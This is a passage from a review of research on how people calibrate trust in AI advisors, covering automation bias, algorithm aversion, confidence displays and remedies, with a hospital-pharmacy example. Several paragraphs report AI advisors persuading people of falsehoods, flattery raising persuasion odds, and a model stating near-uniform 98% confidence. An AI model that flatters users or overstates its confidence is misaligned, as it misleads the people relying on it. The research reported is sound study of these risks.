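In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy. The analogies made the accuracy figure easier to understand, but they did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions with it.

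### From a few answers to the next task

People who use one model for many things carry their opinion of it from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated AI system to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. People whose estimate of its accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

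Some carry-over from one task to the next is reasonable if systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, though Biswas and colleagues treat it as a failure to start afresh. In Ren and colleagues' tables of data, the correlation between one model's scores on neighbouring tasks was only 0.19, which would justify carrying over about two points in ten. By that rough standard, people carry over too much, but not an absurd amount.

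Within each task, people changed their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required. For example, if the evidence should have lowered an estimate from 80% to 70%, a typical person would have lowered it only to about 75%. The two habits make each other worse, because someone who starts with too high an opinion of the advisor from grammar checking will also be slow to lower it when the travel plans go wrong.

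Experience with people can mislead us about machines. We expect a colleague who can calculate a difficult dose to be able to convert pounds to kilograms. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that Vafa and colleagues found people good at predicting from one task how another person will do on a second, but poor at predicting this for a language model. It also reports that Dreyfuss and Raux found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models, although those ideas don't apply.

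A better model can do worse in use because of how people generalise from its answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) recorded these generalisations and used them to predict which questions people would give a model. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose for them. Suppose a hospital's old model fails visibly on hard cases, so pharmacists use it only for routine ones, and it gets 95% of those right. A new model gets 97% of routine cases and 80% of hard ones right. If its first few hard answers are impressive, the pharmacists may start giving it equal numbers of both, and its accuracy in use will be about 88.5%, lower than the old model's 95%.

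### Learning to read an AI system's confidence

Overconfident models would do less harm if users learned to discount their claims. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can do this. The study showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI system's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that verdict. Participants had to say whether the verdict was right. The colours were actually equally common, so the only useful clue was the stated confidence. After each of 50 trials, participants found out whether they had judged correctly.

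The system was right half the time in every group, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed. In the overconfident group, for example, the best strategy was to believe the system only when its stated confidence was above 75%. In the reversed group, the system was more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| The system's stated confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
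|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence about as well as they learned to use the standard scale. The reversed scale was much harder, and 44% of that group never learned it, compared with less than 15% of each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers attribute this to people's initial assumption that higher confidence means higher accuracy. Most of those who failed ended up ignoring the confidence scores instead of learning to read them in reverse.

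The experiment made learning easy. Participants were told the truth within seconds, 50 times in about nine minutes, and the scores were so informative that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. A pharmacist may wait months for the truth, if it comes at all. She also has little to learn from if a model states about 98% confidence for nearly every answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

Correcting the model's probabilities before anyone at the hospital saw them might not be enough to change people's decisions. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, found that calibration alone was not enough to bring people's decisions closer to a model's predictions. In one of their two experiments, people saw a rain forecast and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, they decided whether to approve loans. People reported about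 the same trust in the model whether or not it was calibrated.

The researchers got a stronger response by also allowing for the way people distort probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk, people treat a stated probability p as if it were

p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ measures the distortion. With the researchers' value of 0.71, people treat 90% as about 79% and 5% as about 11%. Nizri and colleagues therefore displayed numbers more extreme than the calibrated ones, so that people would perceive the right probability, and decisions then followed the predictions more closely. This might suit a weather app. It would be dangerous at the hospital, where someone who applied the 95% rule to the displayed figures would accept answers that she ought to recheck.

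The way a warning is displayed also affects how people respond. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from a language model, half of which were wrong. Participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or the uncertain words highlighted in red, while a control group saw no uncertainty information. Highlighting words, the most detailed warning, made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate.

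### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An error of *commission* is following a wrong recommendation, as when a pharmacist changes a correct dose on a model's advice. An error of *omission* is missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when the pharmacist never looks at a dangerous prescription.

In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automatic aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid missed it 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it. When the aid recommended something that the other instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time, although they knew those instruments were completely reliable. Professional pilots also made both kinds of error in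 a simulator.

Medical training doesn't prevent people from following an AI's wrong advice. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI system's suggestion. The least experienced classified about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%. If the system were right 90% of the time, an inexperienced radiologist with these rates would classify about 74% of the mammograms correctly, well below the system's own rate.

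Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues found a similar problem with a language model in 2025. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice had no planted errors scored about 85%. Those whose advice had deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%, even though they had all been trained to use AI.

Most of these studies measure only errors of commission, because the advisor comments on every case. The hospital's records have the same gap. B's 90% is based entirely on 600 prescriptions that the software had flagged, so the record doesn't show how many dangerous prescriptions the software missed, or whether pharmacists have stopped looking for them.

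In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion*. They found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it forecast better than people did. If a pharmacist working alone is right 80% of the time and stops using a 90% accurate advisor after one bad answer, she will make twice as many mistakes as she would by following it.

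Automation bias requires errors that people don't notice, because nobody reports the outcome or they are too busy to look, while aversion tends to follow errors that they do notice. People's responses also depend on the kind of task. Yin and colleagues cite research in which people preferred an algorithm's predictions about song popularity and romantic matches to a human expert's, but distrusted a system that recommended jokes, even though it outperformed human recommenders. The preference for algorithms also weakened when the alternative was the person's own judgment instead of an expert's.

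Biswas and colleagues describe experiments in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. Hospital staff who had a bad month with one supplier's software could therefore become reluctant to use a good model from another.

Reacting more strongly to failures than to successes can be rational. Suppose an overseer thinks an advisor is either 95% or 80% accurate. A wrong answer is four times as likely if the advisor is 80% accurate (0.20/0.05), but a right answer is only about 1.2 times as likely if it is 95% accurate (0.95/0.80). She would therefore need to see about eight right answers to offset one wrong answer. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, people who became wary of the mixed GPT-5 were also being reasonable, since an advisor that is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than a coin flip. Losing confidence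 in an advisor becomes aversion only when people then choose something less accurate.

### Labels, length and polish

People care about observable traits, but not always the most useful ones. Yin and colleagues describe a study by Kennedy and others, who showed people pairs of imaginary models for predicting whether criminals would reoffend and asked which they preferred. Their choices depended most on the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less on whether the training data were relevant. A hospital that chose this way might prefer a well-known company's model trained on a billion web pages to another model trained on a million prescriptions.

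Labelling an advisor as AI may matter less than how it writes. Jones and colleagues called every advisor in their fourth experiment "an advisor", but 94% of people who had talked to GPT-5 recognised it as AI. Of those who had talked to a human, 53% wrongly thought their advisor was AI. The people who made this mistake gave in to the advisor in the final conversation 51% of the time, compared with 47% for those who knew their advisor was human, a difference that chance could easily explain. Believing that an advisor was AI therefore did not explain GPT-5's advantage, although a test that assigned the labels at random would be better evidence.

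GPT-5's messages were typically about four times as long as the human advisors' (237 characters against 56), and 59% of its conversations included mathematics, compared with 13% of theirs. Experiment 3 came closer to isolating the effect of argument by comparing participants who had a conversation with the advisor with others who saw only a one-line message giving its answer. In the final round, where the advisor was always wrong, conversations persuaded 42% of people and the one-line messages 17%. Longer conversations were no more persuasive than shorter ones, so the difference came from having an argument at all, not from its length.

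Argument can also help people notice that something is wrong. In the earlier rounds of that experiment, among people without feedback, advisors in conversation won over 81% of those who disagreed when they argued for the truth and 48% when they argued for a falsehood. With one-line messages, the truth had no advantage (25% against 32%). This protection depends on already knowing something about the question, and most people ask an AI system about things they are unsure of. Across all four experiments, the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% confident in their original answer, and about one point with people who were 50% confident.

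When the advisor's first message flattered the participant, the odds of persuading them were about two and a half times as high, even after allowing for how the participant had opened the conversation. Advisors that appealed to authority were less likely to persuade. These are only associations, since the researchers did not randomly assign which advisors would flatter. Participants who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no harder to persuade about it, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

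Showing people how a model works doesn't reliably make them more careful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) compared simple models whose workings people could see with models whose workings were hidden. People could predict the output of a clear model with few features, but they did not follow its predictions more closely, and they were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that a system's accuracy affected trust more than whether its explanations truthfully reflected how it worked. It is reassuring that accuracy matters more, but the finding also suggests that users would lose little trust in an accurate model if its explanations were misleading.

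### Remedies

Feedback on whether the advisor was right has the best support as a way to help people match their trust to its performance. It helped people tell a helpful advisor from an unhelpful one in Jones and colleagues' experiments, made them rely less on whether the advisor agreed with them in Lu and Yin's, and taught them to interpret an advisor's miscalibrated confidence in Li and Steyvers'. Exposure to an advisor without feedback did much less. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people judged an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions without being told which were right. Their trust did not become better matched to the system's performance over time.

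The hospital's senior pharmacists already mark a sample of the model's answers, so the easiest improvement would be to show the verdicts to the people who acted on those answers, ideally the next day. The hospital could also run drills using old prescriptions with known correct answers, and plant wrong advice in some of them. If the staff accept 12 of 20 planted errors, their commission error rate is about 60%, and they can see which errors they missed. To catch omissions, the hospital would also have to include unflagged prescriptions, some of them dangerous.

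Warning people about specific weaknesses can help where experience does not. Ventura and colleagues tried five introductions to the skin-lesion system. Only one improved the match between people's trust in individual assessments and the system's performance. That introduction showed them that rotating or blurring a photograph slightly, or changing its brightness, could greatly change the assessment. Showing people good and bad examples of the system's work without this warning did not have the same effect. Even so, the set of lesions someone saw mattered much more than the introduction they read.

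This gives some support to showing accuracy by type of case, though it is not a direct test. If pharmacists see only B's overall accuracy of 90%, they will probably apply it to every patient, including children, for whom B was right only 80% of the time. A screen showing "right for 32 of 40 children" would give them the relevant record when they need it, in the frequency format that made people less impressed by a 50% accurate machine.

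Another remedy is to have users decide before they see the advice. Ventura and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which this reduced over-reliance. It makes users look at the case itself and leaves a record of what they would have done alone. But it isn't sufficient, since everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments had committed to an answer beforehand, and many still abandoned correct ones. A pharmacist who works through every case first also saves no time by having an advisor, so the hospital might require this only for the most dangerous drugs and a random sample of the rest.

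Aversion to algorithms needs a different remedy. In a later experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts if they could adjust them slightly than if they couldn't. The hospital could let pharmacists change a recommended dose within narrow limits, then score both the recommended and the changed dose to see whether the changes help.

A system can also give advice only when it is likely to help the user. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* describes such a design by Noti and Chen, and people made better decisions with it than with a system that always gave advice. At the hospital, such a system might give no advice on routine adult doses that pharmacists nearly always get right. But the pharmacists would have to know that the absence of advice doesn't mean approval, or the hospital would have fewer errors of commission but more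 errors of omission.
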